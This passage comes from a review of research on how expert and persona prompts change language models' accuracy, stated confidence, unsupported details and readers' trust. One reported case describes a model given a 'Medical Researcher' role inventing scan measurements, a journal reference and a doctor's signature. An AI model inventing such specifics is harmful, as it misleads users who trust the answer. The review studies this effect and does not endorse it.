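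The clinicians' preferences on safety support the AI judges less than the study suggests. The researchers chose pairs on which all three AI judges had agreed, and the judges had favored the medical role in exactly half of them. If the clinicians' confident answers were spread evenly over these pairs and always matched the judges' choices, they would have favored the medical role about 50% of the time. They actually favored it 77.5% of the time.

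### Economist biographies

Every quarter, a panel of experts predicts euro-area inflation, economic growth and unemployment for the European Central Bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters. Iadisernia and Camassa (2025), in *Prompting for Policy*, had GPT-4o answer 50 rounds of the survey, from 2013 to 2025. For each round, the model answered once with each of 2,368 descriptions of economic experts, which gave details such as research interests and experience. The researchers had removed any description that mentioned a real person, such as Mario Draghi, a former president of the bank. The study therefore tests generic expert roles, though they are far more detailed than a job title.

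GPT-4o also answered each round 100 times without a description. Its average error differed from the personas' by only 0.01 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.31). Which expert the model played also made little difference. For inflation in the current year, the standard deviation among the personas' forecasts was typically 0.03 percentage points, compared with 0.16 among the human experts. In a typical round, at least half of the personas gave the same number.

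The prompt may have left little for a role to change. It included the latest economic data, the bank's most recent policy statement and the human panel's median forecasts from the previous round. A model that stayed close to those medians would give much the same answer in any role. The prompt also opened by telling the model it was taking part in the survey. If the comparison runs kept that line, the model already had a kind of forecaster role in them, and the result shows only that a biography added nothing to that role.

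A similar study of the US survey, by Hansen and colleagues, reached a different result. Iadisernia and Camassa report that its personas were based on the education, employers and job titles of actual survey participants, and that accuracy fell when a generic forecaster prompt replaced them. Descriptions of real participants may contain information that a random economist's biography lacks, but the studies differ in too many other ways to tell whether this explains the different results.

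We can learn little about confidence from either result. Iadisernia and Camassa asked for single numbers, such as 2.1% inflation. They did not ask the survey's questions about probabilities, which they left for future work.

### Superforecaster prompts

Forecasts of yes-or-no events do reveal confidence, because a forecast of 90% or 10% expresses more certainty than a forecast of 55%. Researchers usually grade them with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

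A popular role for forecasting is the superforecaster, a person with a record of unusually accurate predictions. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025), Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues tried 38 prompts on GPT-4o, two Claude models and Llama 3.1 405B, using 100 questions about events in late 2024. One prompt began "You are a highly accurate superforecaster, known for making well-calibrated predictions." The control prompt only asked for a probability.

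| Prompt | Average distance from 50% | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 13.4 points | n/a |
| Superforecaster role | 17.1 points | −0.001 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 17.2 points | −0.011 |
| Propose several answers, then choose | 17.5 points | +0.033 |
| Bayesian reasoning | 19.9 points | +0.030 |

Only the last two changes in Brier score were statistically significant, and both were for the worse. The superforecaster role moved forecasts almost 4 percentage points further from 50% on average, with no detectable gain in accuracy. The average forecast stayed at 45.3%, so the shifts toward "yes" and "no" balanced out.

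This looks like confidence inflation, but the Brier score can't confirm it. Suppose a forecaster picks the right side 65% of the time. The Brier score is 0.228 whether the forecaster always gives the chosen side a probability of 63.4%, which is slightly underconfident, or 67.1%, which is slightly overconfident. The role could therefore have moved the models from slight underconfidence to slight overconfidence without changing the score. The test was also too small to rule out a real change in the score of about 0.01 in either direction.

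Expertise may not explain the bolder forecasts either. Step-by-step reasoning moved them just as far, and the superforecaster prompt may have led the models to write an analysis first, because it continued "Then provide a probabilistic estimate".

Longer role prompts did no better. In a second experiment, Schoenegger and colleagues added two reasoning models and a detailed prompt that described how superforecasters work. This prompt changed the Brier score by −0.002. Another prompt took the models through seven steps, one of which told them to think like a superforecaster and gave the statistician Nate Silver as an example. That prompt changed the score by +0.004. Neither change was significant, and the second prompt had too many other parts to isolate the effect of Silver's name.

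Earlier work also suggests this. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024) gave people GPT-4 Turbo as an assistant, either in the role of a superforecaster or with instructions to give noisy advice. Both groups forecast better than people with a weaker assistant that gave no predictions, but the two groups did not differ significantly from each other (p = .391). The people with the superforecaster may have benefited mainly from the stronger model.

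Forecasting has a similar threshold problem. *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (2024) tested prompts based on superforecasters' methods and found that the apparent success of its basic forecaster probably came from the model's bias toward low probabilities. That bias improves scores when most of the events in the test don't happen, just as a bias toward answering "emergency" improves scores on a set of emergencies.

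*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) contains the one test that gave named forecasters a central part. It compared two prompts on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. One told the model that it was a superforecaster. The other asked it to write a script, set on the day the answer became known, in which Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock discussed the outcome. Tetlock is a psychologist known for research on superforecasters and a co-author of the study by Schoenegger and colleagues. Both prompts came with the same news summaries.

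Most models did worse with the script. The Brier score of OpenAI's o3 rose from 0.135 to 0.199, and that of Claude 3.6 Sonnet from 0.181 to 0.235. Qwen3-235B improved slightly, from 0.192 to 0.187. The names may not be the cause, because the script differed from the direct prompt in several other ways. It was fiction, and it described the two forecasters as never wrong. That invites near-certain predictions, which the Brier score penalizes heavily when they fail. Lu also didn't test the models without a role, so the comparison can't show whether either prompt was better or worse than just asking the question.

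## Stated confidence under expert and lay roles

Xu and colleagues ran the most direct test of how much confidence a model states in its own answers, using three models from the first half of 2024 (Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o). The models predicted higher scores in the role of an expert and lower scores in the role of a layman, but their accuracy was about the same in both. The triage study instead took its confidence figures from token probabilities, and the forecasting studies asked for the chance of an event.

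This looks like confidence inflation, but the prompts asked how many questions the expert would get right, not how sure the model was. The roles were also generic, and none of the studies below tested a named persona.

### Estimating a score without answering

Xu and colleagues based their tests on 2008 work by Don Moore and Paul Healy, who set out to explain why people overestimate their scores on hard quizzes and underestimate them on easy ones. The models answered multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. The high school and college questions came from MMLU, and the hardest came from GPQA, a set written by people who hold or are working toward PhDs.

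The usual way to measure stated confidence is to ask for an answer and a confidence level in the same reply. Models then tend to state 80% to 100%, however hard the question. Xu and colleagues' alternative, answer-free confidence estimation, separates the two requests:

1. The model gets ten questions and replies with ten option letters. The share of right letters is its accuracy.
2. In a separate prompt, the model gets the same ten questions and estimates how many it can answer correctly, from 0 to 10. It gives no answers and no explanation.
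3. The researchers divide the estimate by ten, so 7 out of 10 counts as 70% confidence.
4. They compare confidence with accuracy over many blocks of ten questions, using ECE.

The fairest comparison is with a version that also used blocks of ten but had the model answer first. In that version, GPT-4o estimated that it had 69.4% of GPQA chemistry questions right, but it had 38.9%. With the answer-free method, it estimated 51.1% and got 37.8% right, so it was overconfident by 13 points instead of 31. On high school questions, the two methods gave nearly the same estimates.

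Across all nine combinations of subject and level, GPT-4o's average ECE fell from 23.2 points with the usual method to 13.2 with the answer-free one, a reduction of 43%. Xu and colleagues report 58%, but that appears to be Claude's figure, because their table swaps the two models' averages. The answer-free method can also make calibration worse on easy questions. In college biology, Llama's ECE rose from 1.4 points to 17.1 because its stated confidence was now lower than its accuracy.

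The estimates also depended on how the researchers arranged the questions. GPT-4o's ECE in college physics was 17 points with the original blocks of ten, 11 with the questions shuffled and 27 with blocks of five. Xu and colleagues found no substantial difference between the arrangements overall, but shifts this large mean that a small difference between two roles could come from the layout of the prompt.

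### Estimates for experts and laymen

The tests used three roles: an expert in the subject, a layman (someone with no training in it) and a randomly chosen person. To measure accuracy, the prompt told the model "You are a" followed by the role, and the model answered ten questions. To measure confidence, a separate prompt described a person called A, for example as an expert in physics, and asked the model to consider A's ability and estimate how many of the ten questions A could answer correctly.

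Xu and colleagues combined these results into an overplacement score:

Overplacement = (confidence for the role − accuracy in the role) − (confidence for itself − accuracy as itself)

Psychologists normally use "overplacement" for people who rank themselves too high compared with others. Here the sign is reversed, and a positive score means that the model ranks the character too high compared with itself. An invented example shows the arithmetic for a model that gets six questions out of ten right in every role:

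| Whose score the model estimates | Estimate | Model's right answers | Confidence minus accuracy | Overplacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own, with no role | 7 | 6 | +10 points | n/a |
| An expert's | 9 | 6 | +30 points | +20 points |
| A random person's | 5 | 6 | −10 points | −20 points |
| A layman's | 3 | 6 | −30 points | −40 points |

When accuracy is the same in every role, it cancels out of the formula, so the score is the difference between two estimates, such as 9 − 7 for the expert.

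In the real tests, all three models had positive scores for the expert and negative scores for the layman. For the random person, Llama and GPT-4o had negative scores, while Claude's estimates were close to balanced. Xu and colleagues present these results in charts and give only the direction of each effect in the text. They describe accuracy as relatively consistent across the roles and conclude that expert personas can easily inflate models' confidence.

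A single estimate for ten questions also can't show whether a role raises confidence equally on right and wrong answers, so the tests measure calibration but not discrimination. The accuracy percentages for GPQA biology imply a set of 70 questions. If the role tests used the same set, they produced only seven estimates per model and role.

### Whose confidence is it?

The conclusion about inflated confidence holds only if the estimate for A is the model's own confidence. If real experts in the invented example got nine questions right and real laymen got three, the model would have described both groups perfectly. The formula would still give it 20 points of overplacement for the expert, because it compares the estimate with the model's six right answers rather than an expert's nine. In experiments with people, the "others" have scores of their own, but no expert or layman took the test here.

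The results therefore show that a model, sensibly, predicts better performance from an expert than from a layperson. They don't show that a model playing an expert would attach 90% confidence to its own answers, because the answers and the estimates came from separate prompts. When a user reads "As a physicist, I am 90% sure", the number comes with a specific answer and seems to be the model's confidence in it. Asking "How many can you answer?" while the model is in the role would come closer to that situation, though "you" could still mean the character. The later section on testing explains how better wording can distinguish the model from the character.

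A named persona would make the ambiguity worse. If the questions were about the age of the Earth, a model asked to play Lord Kelvin would be right to predict a low score for him, even if it could answer every question itself.

The comparison with the model's own estimate has another weakness, because the wording changed along with the role. The question about the model's own score used "you", while the question about the expert's score used "A". Xia and colleagues point out that confidence scores can fluctuate with minor changes to a prompt, though most of the methods they tested were stable when the prompt's meaning stayed the same. That result may not apply here, because changing "you" to "A" also changes the meaning. The comparison between the expert and the layman avoids this problem, since both questions were about A.

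When Xu and colleagues tested demographic roles, they assigned the model a race, a gender and an age group, then asked how many questions "you" could answer. Llama and Claude underestimated their scores in every role, and their estimates were lower in female roles than in male ones. GPT-4o's estimates hardly varied between roles. Accuracy changed little in any model. The results for Asian roles are unclear because the paper's introduction describes them as more confident than roles of other races, but its conclusion lists them among the underconfident roles.

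The general underconfidence may again fit the character, since most people in any demographic group would do badly on college physics. That doesn't justify the difference in confidence between men and women, which Xu and colleagues attribute to stereotypes.

A model's stated confidence in an answer can depend as much on whose answer it is as on the role the model plays. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) gave six open models MMLU questions with a proposed answer and asked how likely it was to be correct. The answer appeared either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. They tried all four options for each question, so most of the proposed answers were wrong.

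The models were more confident in the same answer when it appeared as their own. The average difference was 18 percentage points when they gave a percentage, 27 when they chose a phrase between "very low" and "very high", and 16 when the researchers used the probability that the model assigned to the word "true". The models hadn't necessarily chosen these answers, so an answer's place in the conversation was enough to raise confidence.

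Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues didn't test roles, so we don't know whether a model treats an expert character's answer as its own. If it does, a user who asks for an answer and a confidence level in the same conversation will probably see higher stated confidence than Xu and colleagues' method produces. But the same increase would occur without a role, so it wouldn't necessarily widen the gap between stated confidence with and without a role.

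### Why stated confidence can move by itself

Studies of models' internal workings suggest that a model's stated confidence is largely separate from its chance of being right. A role could therefore change how confident a model sounds without changing its accuracy.

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, examined three families of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained one simple formula to predict how often a model would answer a question correctly over repeated attempts, and another to predict the confidence it would state. Both formulas used the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that its layers produce as it processes text. Both formulas worked, and in Qwen2.5-7B, predicted accuracy had a correlation of 0.80 with actual accuracy, even though nobody had asked the model about its confidence.

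The two formulas relied on almost unrelated patterns in the activations. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was below 0.04 in every layer. The model therefore held useful information about its chance of being right, but its stated confidence reflected little of it.

Miao and Ungar then pushed the model's activations toward or away from the pattern for high confidence. On MMLU questions, Llama 3.1 8B's average stated confidence was 48.5% without a push, and it ranged from 19% to 88% depending on the push. An expert role might have a similar effect through the prompt, though they didn't test this.

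Their results may also help explain why answer-free estimation works. When a model only rated its confidence, the patterns for high confidence and high accuracy were weakly aligned, with a similarity of up to +0.26. When it also solved the problem in the same reply, the similarity was negative in every layer, falling as low as −0.63. Those two figures come from different layers, so they exaggerate the contrast.

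Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that produce high confidence. They asked two 3-billion-parameter models factual questions, then asked for a confidence score from 0 to 99 for each answer. When a model answered incorrectly, they replaced its answer with the correct one before asking for the score. They then traced which parts of the model accounted for the change in its preference for high scores over low ones.

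A small group of components, mostly in the middle and later layers, produced most of the preference for high confidence scores. Removing 3,000 connections, less than 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74–79% of that preference. In the Qwen model, weakening the contribution of ten components reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.49 to 0.11 on PopQA, a set of factual questions, and from 0.28 to 0.19 on MMLU.

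These components made the model more confident in an answer because it had given that answer, whether or not the answer was true. In one example, the model wrongly gave Henry Feilden's occupation as "architect". The researchers replaced this with the correct "politician", the plausible but wrong "priest" and the absurd "board game". Over many such cases, all three kinds of replacement lowered the preference for high scores by almost the same amount (8.5, 7.7 and 8.7 respectively on the researchers' scale).

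Zhao and colleagues searched for the components only in cases where the correct answer sharply lowered confidence, so this finding doesn't cover every wrong answer. In other cases the correct answer raised confidence, and a different set of components was responsible. The top ten components in the two sets didn't overlap. Models may therefore have one mechanism that responds to the truth and another that favors high scores regardless of it. Zhao and colleagues, like Miao and Ungar, didn't test whether a role affects either mechanism.

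How confident a model seems can also depend on whether it answers in words or numbers. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, gave Qwen3-4B short stories about an object hidden in one of several boxes. In 300 of the 450 stories, the clues left more than one possible box. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of these cases when it completed a sentence in words, 27% when it could say "I don't know", and 80% when it had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5.

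Part of the 80% may come from the question, since a model could be fully confident that the right answer is "maybe". But Mazzaccara and colleagues also found the difference inside the model, where certainty was the default and uncertainty depended on a small set of features. Strengthening 20 of these features corrected 32 of 34 errors in words but only 1 of 241 errors in numbers. At least in this small model, a prompt could change how certain an answer sounds and leave the number given with it almost unchanged.

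### Praise, criticism and irrelevant text

Text that has nothing to do with expertise can raise stated confidence too. Zhang and colleagues tested this on eight tasks with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Before the task, they added criticism such as "Your last answer was full of mistakes", praise such as "You are a genius", or a sentence about discussing philosophy with a toaster. They also tried telling the models to base their stated confidence on their internal probabilities.

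| Text added to the prompt | Average stated confidence (0–10) | Correlation with token-probability confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 0.27 |
| Criticism | 8.61 | 0.15 |
| Praise | 8.81 | 0.13 |
| Irrelevant text | 8.65 | 0.18 |
| Instruction to use internal probabilities | 8.40 | 0.22 |

Praise raised confidence the most, by 0.38 points on the ten-point scale, and this increase also has the strongest statistical support (p = 0.001, against 0.02 for irrelevant text and 0.03 for criticism). The last instruction made no significant difference to either measure. The effects on confidence are small, about 2 to 4 percentage points. The weaker correlations may matter more, because they mean that stated confidence tracked the model's own answer probabilities less closely.

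"You are a genius" is the closest of these to an expert role, though it names no profession. Irrelevant text had more than half the effect of praise, so much of the increase may come from adding any text. Zhang and colleagues compared confidence with token probabilities rather than accuracy in this test, so we can't tell whether the increases made calibration worse.

A prompt can also lower stated confidence without assigning a role. *SteerConf* (2025) used five levels of instruction, from "very cautious" to "very confident", and found that telling a model to be cautious can have this effect. Many expert prompts combine a role with similar instructions. For example, the superforecaster prompt described earlier also mentioned "well-calibrated predictions". If such a prompt changes confidence, the cause could be the role, the instruction or both.

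### Opposite results and newer models

Expert roles don't always make answers sound more certain. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* suggests that they encourage more cautious language, broader context and more structured recommendations. It didn't measure confidence as a number, so its finding doesn't directly contradict Xu and colleagues. A long answer in an expert's voice could contain more qualifications and still come with a higher confidence score, especially if the wording and the score depend on partly different processes. By contrast, the superforecaster role made numerical forecasts bolder.

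No 2026 study appears to have repeated the expert and layman test on newer models, but their confidence without a role gives some idea of what to expect. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models to predict their success on coding tasks before attempting them, which is close to answer-free estimation. Newer and larger models typically predicted their success no more accurately than older and smaller ones. Claude models were an exception, becoming steadily less overconfident with each successive model.

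A model that predicts its own success well might resist the influence of a role, or it might be better at predicting how an expert would do. In Xu and colleagues' test, a model that ignored the role would give the same estimate for an expert and a layman. A model that accurately predicted how each would do would give very different estimates, and so would appear to have a serious confidence problem.

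## Long answers: expert detail, unsupported specifics and readers' trust

Most of the experiments so far asked a model for a multiple-choice answer, a forecast or a confidence score. People who give a model an expert role often want something longer, such as a clinical guideline, a plan or feedback on their work. A generic expert role usually makes these answers longer and more detailed. It can also add unsupported statistics and citations, but it may add caveats too, so the answers don't necessarily sound more certain.

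Readers tend to trust longer answers more, even when the extra length doesn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The main experiments on readers tested wording, length and style rather than expert roles, and none of the studies in this section used a named persona.

### Real requests with and without a role

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, started with two public collections of conversations between people and chatbots. They selected requests in which the user had assigned a role, such as cardiologist, data scientist or analyst, and made a second version of each without the role. They dropped requests that depended on the role or still hinted at it after it was removed.

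Both versions included the same one to three formal rules that a program could check, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. Eight models each answered about 1,340 pairs of requests. Another model then played the user and continued each conversation for up to five exchanges. This simulated user appears to have received the role in both conditions, so its questions could have hinted at the role even in the no-role conversations. The first exchange is therefore the best place to compare the two conditions.

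An AI judge scored everything except the formal rules. For each request, a model that wasn't shown the role wrote a checklist of three to seven yes-or-no questions, and the judge applied the same checklist to both answers. Scores ranged from 1 (no items passed) to 5 (all items passed). "Expert depth" covers signs of expert reasoning, such as sensible priorities and attention to trade-offs and unusual cases. Each cell below gives the result without a role, then the result with one.

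| Model | Expert depth (1–5) | Avoiding unsupported specifics (1–5) | Answers that met all formal rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.56 → 3.55 | 4.63 → 4.51 | 76.9% → 52.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.84 → 3.76 | 4.70 → 4.62 | 80.3% → 53.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 2.93 → 3.91 | 4.73 → 4.74 | 80.3% → 53.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 3.24 → 4.20 | 4.78 → 4.75 | 84.5% → 55.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.45 → 3.83 | 4.88 → 4.93 | 78.4% → 58.3% |
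| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.26 → 3.25 | 4.78 → 4.73 | 74.9% → 58.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.28 → 3.80 | 4.72 → 4.64 | 89.4% → 60.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.99 → 2.04 | 4.80 → 4.76 | 89.0% → 58.9% |

Expert depth rose clearly in six of the eight models. It barely changed in Llama and Claude, and Claude also became slightly worse at producing complete, usable documents.

In one example of the extra depth, a user asked for a framework, with Python code, for detecting, predicting and preventing sepsis in patients with brain or spinal cord injuries. Without a role, the model outlined a generic prediction system. When the request included the words "as a data scientist", the model added a method for dealing with the small number of septic patients in the data and another for showing clinicians why the system had flagged a patient. It also added a warning that large amounts of fluid, a standard treatment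 for sepsis, can cause dangerous brain swelling in patients with brain injuries. The score for expert depth rose from 1.0 to 4.2.

The warning about fluids is medical knowledge, which a data scientist wouldn't necessarily have. The model evidently had this knowledge already, and the role led to a fuller answer that included it. As with the farmer role that helped with algebra, the benefit went beyond the expertise that the role described. The score doesn't show that the advice was right, because it measures only whether expert considerations are present.

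### Formal rules

With a role, the share of answers that met all the formal rules fell by 17 to 30 percentage points in every model. A program checked these rules, so the drop doesn't depend on an AI judge. Compliance fell most for rules about the body of the answer, such as required or forbidden words, length limits and fixed closing phrases, and less for rules about titles and section labels.

In one case, a user asked for a search pattern that would find mentions of a "13th month salary" in German text, and banned commas from the response. Without a role, the model gave only the pattern. When asked to play an analyst, it added an explanation, which included a note that the pattern had no commas. The explanation itself contained four, which broke the user's rule.

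The odds of meeting a rule were about an eighth as high with a role as without one. Longer answers have more room to break a rule, but adjusting for length made almost no difference. This result is hard to reconcile with the earlier suggestion by Hu and colleagues that roles help models follow instructions but impair recall. A role may instead lead a model to follow one instruction, such as acting like an analyst, and neglect the others.

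### Unsupported specifics

Unsupported specifics are concrete details in an answer, such as statistics, citations or names, that have no basis in the prompt or context. The judge in this study didn't look anything up, so a detail could count as unsupported and still be true.

Scores for avoiding unsupported specifics fell slightly in six models when they were given a role, although the change in the largest Qwen model could easily be chance. Scores stayed level in Qwen3.5-35B and improved a little in GPT-5.4. The largest drop was 0.12 on the five-point scale. The difference was clearer when the judge compared two answers side by side. Across the six models compared this way, which did not include GPT-5.4 or Claude, the judge favored the answer with a role on this measure only 22% to 36% of the time.

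Ji and colleagues categorized 321 failures by hand, which made up 7.3% of the largest Qwen model's responses when it was given a role. Unsupported statistics accounted for 32.7% of the failures and named entities or institutions for 25.2%, followed by technical resources, studies and citations, and web addresses. The researchers didn't categorize failures in the answers given without a role, so the breakdown can't show which kinds of detail the role added.

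In the most extreme example, the user requested a long medical case study that referred to images of the patient. Without a role, the model refused, partly because the images didn't exist. As a "Medical Researcher", it wrote the case study with precise measurements from scans, and later added a journal reference and a doctor's signature that nothing in the conversation supported. With the role, its score for expert depth rose from 1 to 5, while its score for avoiding unsupported specifics fell from 5 to 2.6. The second measure has a weakness, since a model can get a perfect score by refusing the task.

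The small average decline seems to come from longer answers. In the four Qwen models, which had the largest increases in length, the score fell by 0.06 overall but rose by 0.05 among pairs of answers with similar lengths. After a statistical adjustment for length, there was also no detectable effect on the score, and expert depth still improved, but by 0.36 points instead of 0.97.

Adjusting for answer length helps explain the unsupported specifics, but users still get them because the role made the answers longer. The adjustment also suggests that asking for a longer answer without a role could produce about as many.

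These unsupported details can also persist through a conversation. In all four Qwen models, scores for avoiding them dropped by 7 to 8 percentage points between the first and second replies and never returned to their original level. This is partly because the judge read each reply together with all the earlier ones, so an unsupported statistic in the first reply could keep lowering the score.

### How far to trust the AI judge

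The main judge was Qwen3.5-397B, which was also one of the models it judged. To see whether it favored its own answers, Ji and colleagues had three other models score 200 pairs it had written. The table shows how much each judge's score changed when the answer came with a role.

| Judge | Expert depth | Correctness | Avoiding unsupported specifics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | +0.35 | +0.08 | −0.02 |
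| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +0.37 | +0.02 | −0.05 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.28 | −0.07 | −0.16 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +0.05 | −0.15 | −0.20 |

All four judges rated answers given with a role as having more expert depth and more unsupported specifics, but their ratings of correctness differed. In the main results, the Qwen judge's ratings of correctness were higher with a role for most models. Two of the other judges' ratings fell, so the study gives no reliable evidence that a role makes long answers more correct.

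The Qwen judge also found the smallest increase in unsupported specifics, so the main results may understate the problem. The size of the gain in depth is uncertain too, because the same judge gave the same model a gain of 0.96 on the full set of requests, almost three times as large as on these 200 pairs.

Three people also scored 100 pairs without knowing which answers came from prompts that assigned a role. They agreed with the judge about as well as with one another. Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, was 0.60 to 0.70 with the judge and 0.62 among themselves. Agreement was lower on unsupported specifics, at 0.49 to 0.63, mainly because it was hard to decide whether the conversation gave enough support for a detail.

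### More caveats and less clarity

*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* found that generic expert roles made answers longer, as well as deeper and less clear. GPT-4o mini answered the questions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the answers from 1 to 5. The study compared answers given with no role, with a short line such as "You are an experienced cardiologist", and with a prewritten role prompt that encouraged professional terms and a specialist's style. A search program chose the prewritten prompt for each question, either alone or with help from another model.

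| Condition | Depth | Clarity | Accuracy | Safety | Average of six scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 3.64 | 4.90 | 4.05 | 4.69 | 4.39 |
| Short expert role | 3.82 | 4.72 | 4.05 | 4.63 | 4.37 |
| Prewritten role, search only | 3.90 | 4.51 | 3.99 | 4.78 | 4.35 |
| Prewritten role, search and model | 3.92 | 4.55 | 4.01 | 4.81 | 4.38 |

The changes in depth and clarity nearly canceled out in the average score. Accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly. The best prewritten roles scored slightly higher than no role on requests for advice (4.40 against 4.38) and lower on requests to explain a concept (4.32 against 4.44). A more careful discussion of risk may help someone with chest pain, but a specialist's vocabulary may add little for someone who asks how interest rates affect inflation.

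The study suggests that roles make language more cautious, based on a reading of the answers, not a count of hedging words. Safety scores rose with the prewritten prompts but fell slightly with the short expert line. If caveats raised these scores, the caution may have come more from the style the prewritten prompts asked for than from the claim of expertise.

These results count against the claim that expert roles always make a model sound more certain. An answer can become more cautious and more specific at the same time. In an invented example, a model writes, "About 12% of patients relapse within a year, although your own risk may be different." The second half is a caveat, but the 12% is an unsupported specific if the model has no source for it. This sentence would seem less certain than "Some patients relapse" if we counted hedges, but more certain if we counted precise figures.

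Neither study of long answers had the models state their confidence, so neither can show whether the roles inflated it. A model could write more cautiously and still state higher confidence.

### How readers respond to wording and length

Caveats, detail and length matter partly because readers use them to judge an answer. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well people do this. They varied how certain an explanation sounded and how long it was, but didn't use expert roles.

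The 301 participants each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers compared the participants' estimates with the models' confidence, measured by token probabilities that the participants couldn't see.

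With ordinary explanations, the participants' estimates were much less well calibrated than the models' own confidence. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people overestimated the models. Participants were also much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, slightly better than chance, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' confidence. The models' confidence contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but their explanations didn't convey it.

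The size of the overestimate partly reflects the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many on which the models had low confidence, and the models answered only 50% to 63% of them correctly. A reader who expected the models' usual accuracy would have looked overconfident on this set. The choice of questions doesn't explain the poor discrimination, because a reader who overrates every answer can still rate the correct ones higher.

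In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", whatever their actual confidence. They also varied the length:

- **Long explanations** typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model.
- **Short explanations** typically had 24 to 34 words.
- **Bare statements**, such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]", typically had nine words and gave no reasons.

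Participants were more confident in an answer when its wording was more certain. Their confidence was also higher with long explanations than with short ones, and lowest with bare statements. But longer explanations didn't help them spot wrong answers. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements, a difference that the analysis suggests is due to chance.

An expert role could therefore raise readers' trust by making answers longer, but also lower it by adding caveats. The loss of clarity could also matter, though Steyvers and colleagues didn't test that. Their results can't show whether length or caveats would have the stronger effect, because the long explanations in their study came from a different kind of prompt.

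They also simulated models that used cautious wording when their confidence was low and certain wording when it was high, by keeping only participants' estimates for explanations whose wording matched the model's confidence. Both calibration and discrimination improved. Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not, probably because most of them lacked the knowledge to correct a mistake. Caveats are therefore most useful when they mark the doubtful answers. An expert role that adds the same caveats to every answer may lower readers' trust without improving discrimination.

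### Confidence that passes to the reader

Advice from a model can also make people too sure of their own answers. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 1,161 people ten yes-or-no questions each and had them estimate the probability that each of their answers was right. Some participants then saw a model's answer, some also saw its stated confidence, and a control group saw nothing new. Everyone could revise both their answers and their estimates. The models had no expert role and gave no explanation.

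| What participants saw | Right answers, before → after | Confidence, before → after | Overconfidence, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 64.8% → 65.2% | 68.1% → 69.2% | 3.3 → 4.0 points |
| Model's answer | 63.0% → 69.0% | 66.7% → 77.7% | 3.7 → 8.7 points |
| Model's answer and confidence | 62.4% → 69.9% | 68.5% → 84.5% | 6.1 → 14.6 points |

The model's answer helped people get more questions right, but their confidence rose by almost twice as much as their accuracy. When they also saw the model's stated confidence, they became even more overconfident, with no significant further gain in accuracy. The models' (GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.1 8B) average stated confidence on these questions was 85% to 96%, but they got only 62% to 81% right.

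If an expert role raised a model's stated confidence without making it more accurate, readers would probably become more overconfident too. Sun and colleagues didn't test this, and the effect may be weaker when a model expresses confidence only through its wording.

Even advice that doesn't sound certain may raise readers' confidence. In *It Matters How You Say It*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) gave 98 people 40 claims to judge as true or false, with optional advice in eight rhetorical styles. One style stated the key evidence directly, another reasoned step by step, and a third only asked probing questions. The researchers wrote the advice themselves in the form an AI assistant might use, and none of the styles involved an expert role.

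Participants' confidence rose after every style of advice, including the probing questions, which did not improve accuracy. The step-by-step explanations raised accuracy by about 22 percentage points. The style people liked best, which added loosely related background, produced no statistically significant gain in accuracy, so their preferences were a poor guide to which advice helped them.

The rise in confidence may have other explanations, because the study by Sabouri and colleagues had no group that reconsidered the claims without advice. People may grow surer when they take a second look. In the study by Sun and colleagues, confidence in the control group rose by about one point. Each style in the Sabouri study appeared with only five claims, so differences between styles may partly be differences between claims. Sabouri and colleagues also warn that 65% of the claims were false, so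 advice could raise accuracy just by making people more skeptical.

People can learn to discount a bad adviser, but they seem to need feedback. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had participants discuss questions about science, logic and probability with a model that argued for an assigned answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to rely 67% of the time on a model that had always been right and 21% of the time on one that had always been wrong. Without this feedback, the model that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and the one that was always right 38% of the time.

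Jones and colleagues tested persuasive conversation and gave the models no expert role. Their result still matters for expert advice, because people who ask about a symptom or an investment may not find out for months whether the answer was right.

### Expert labels and professional style

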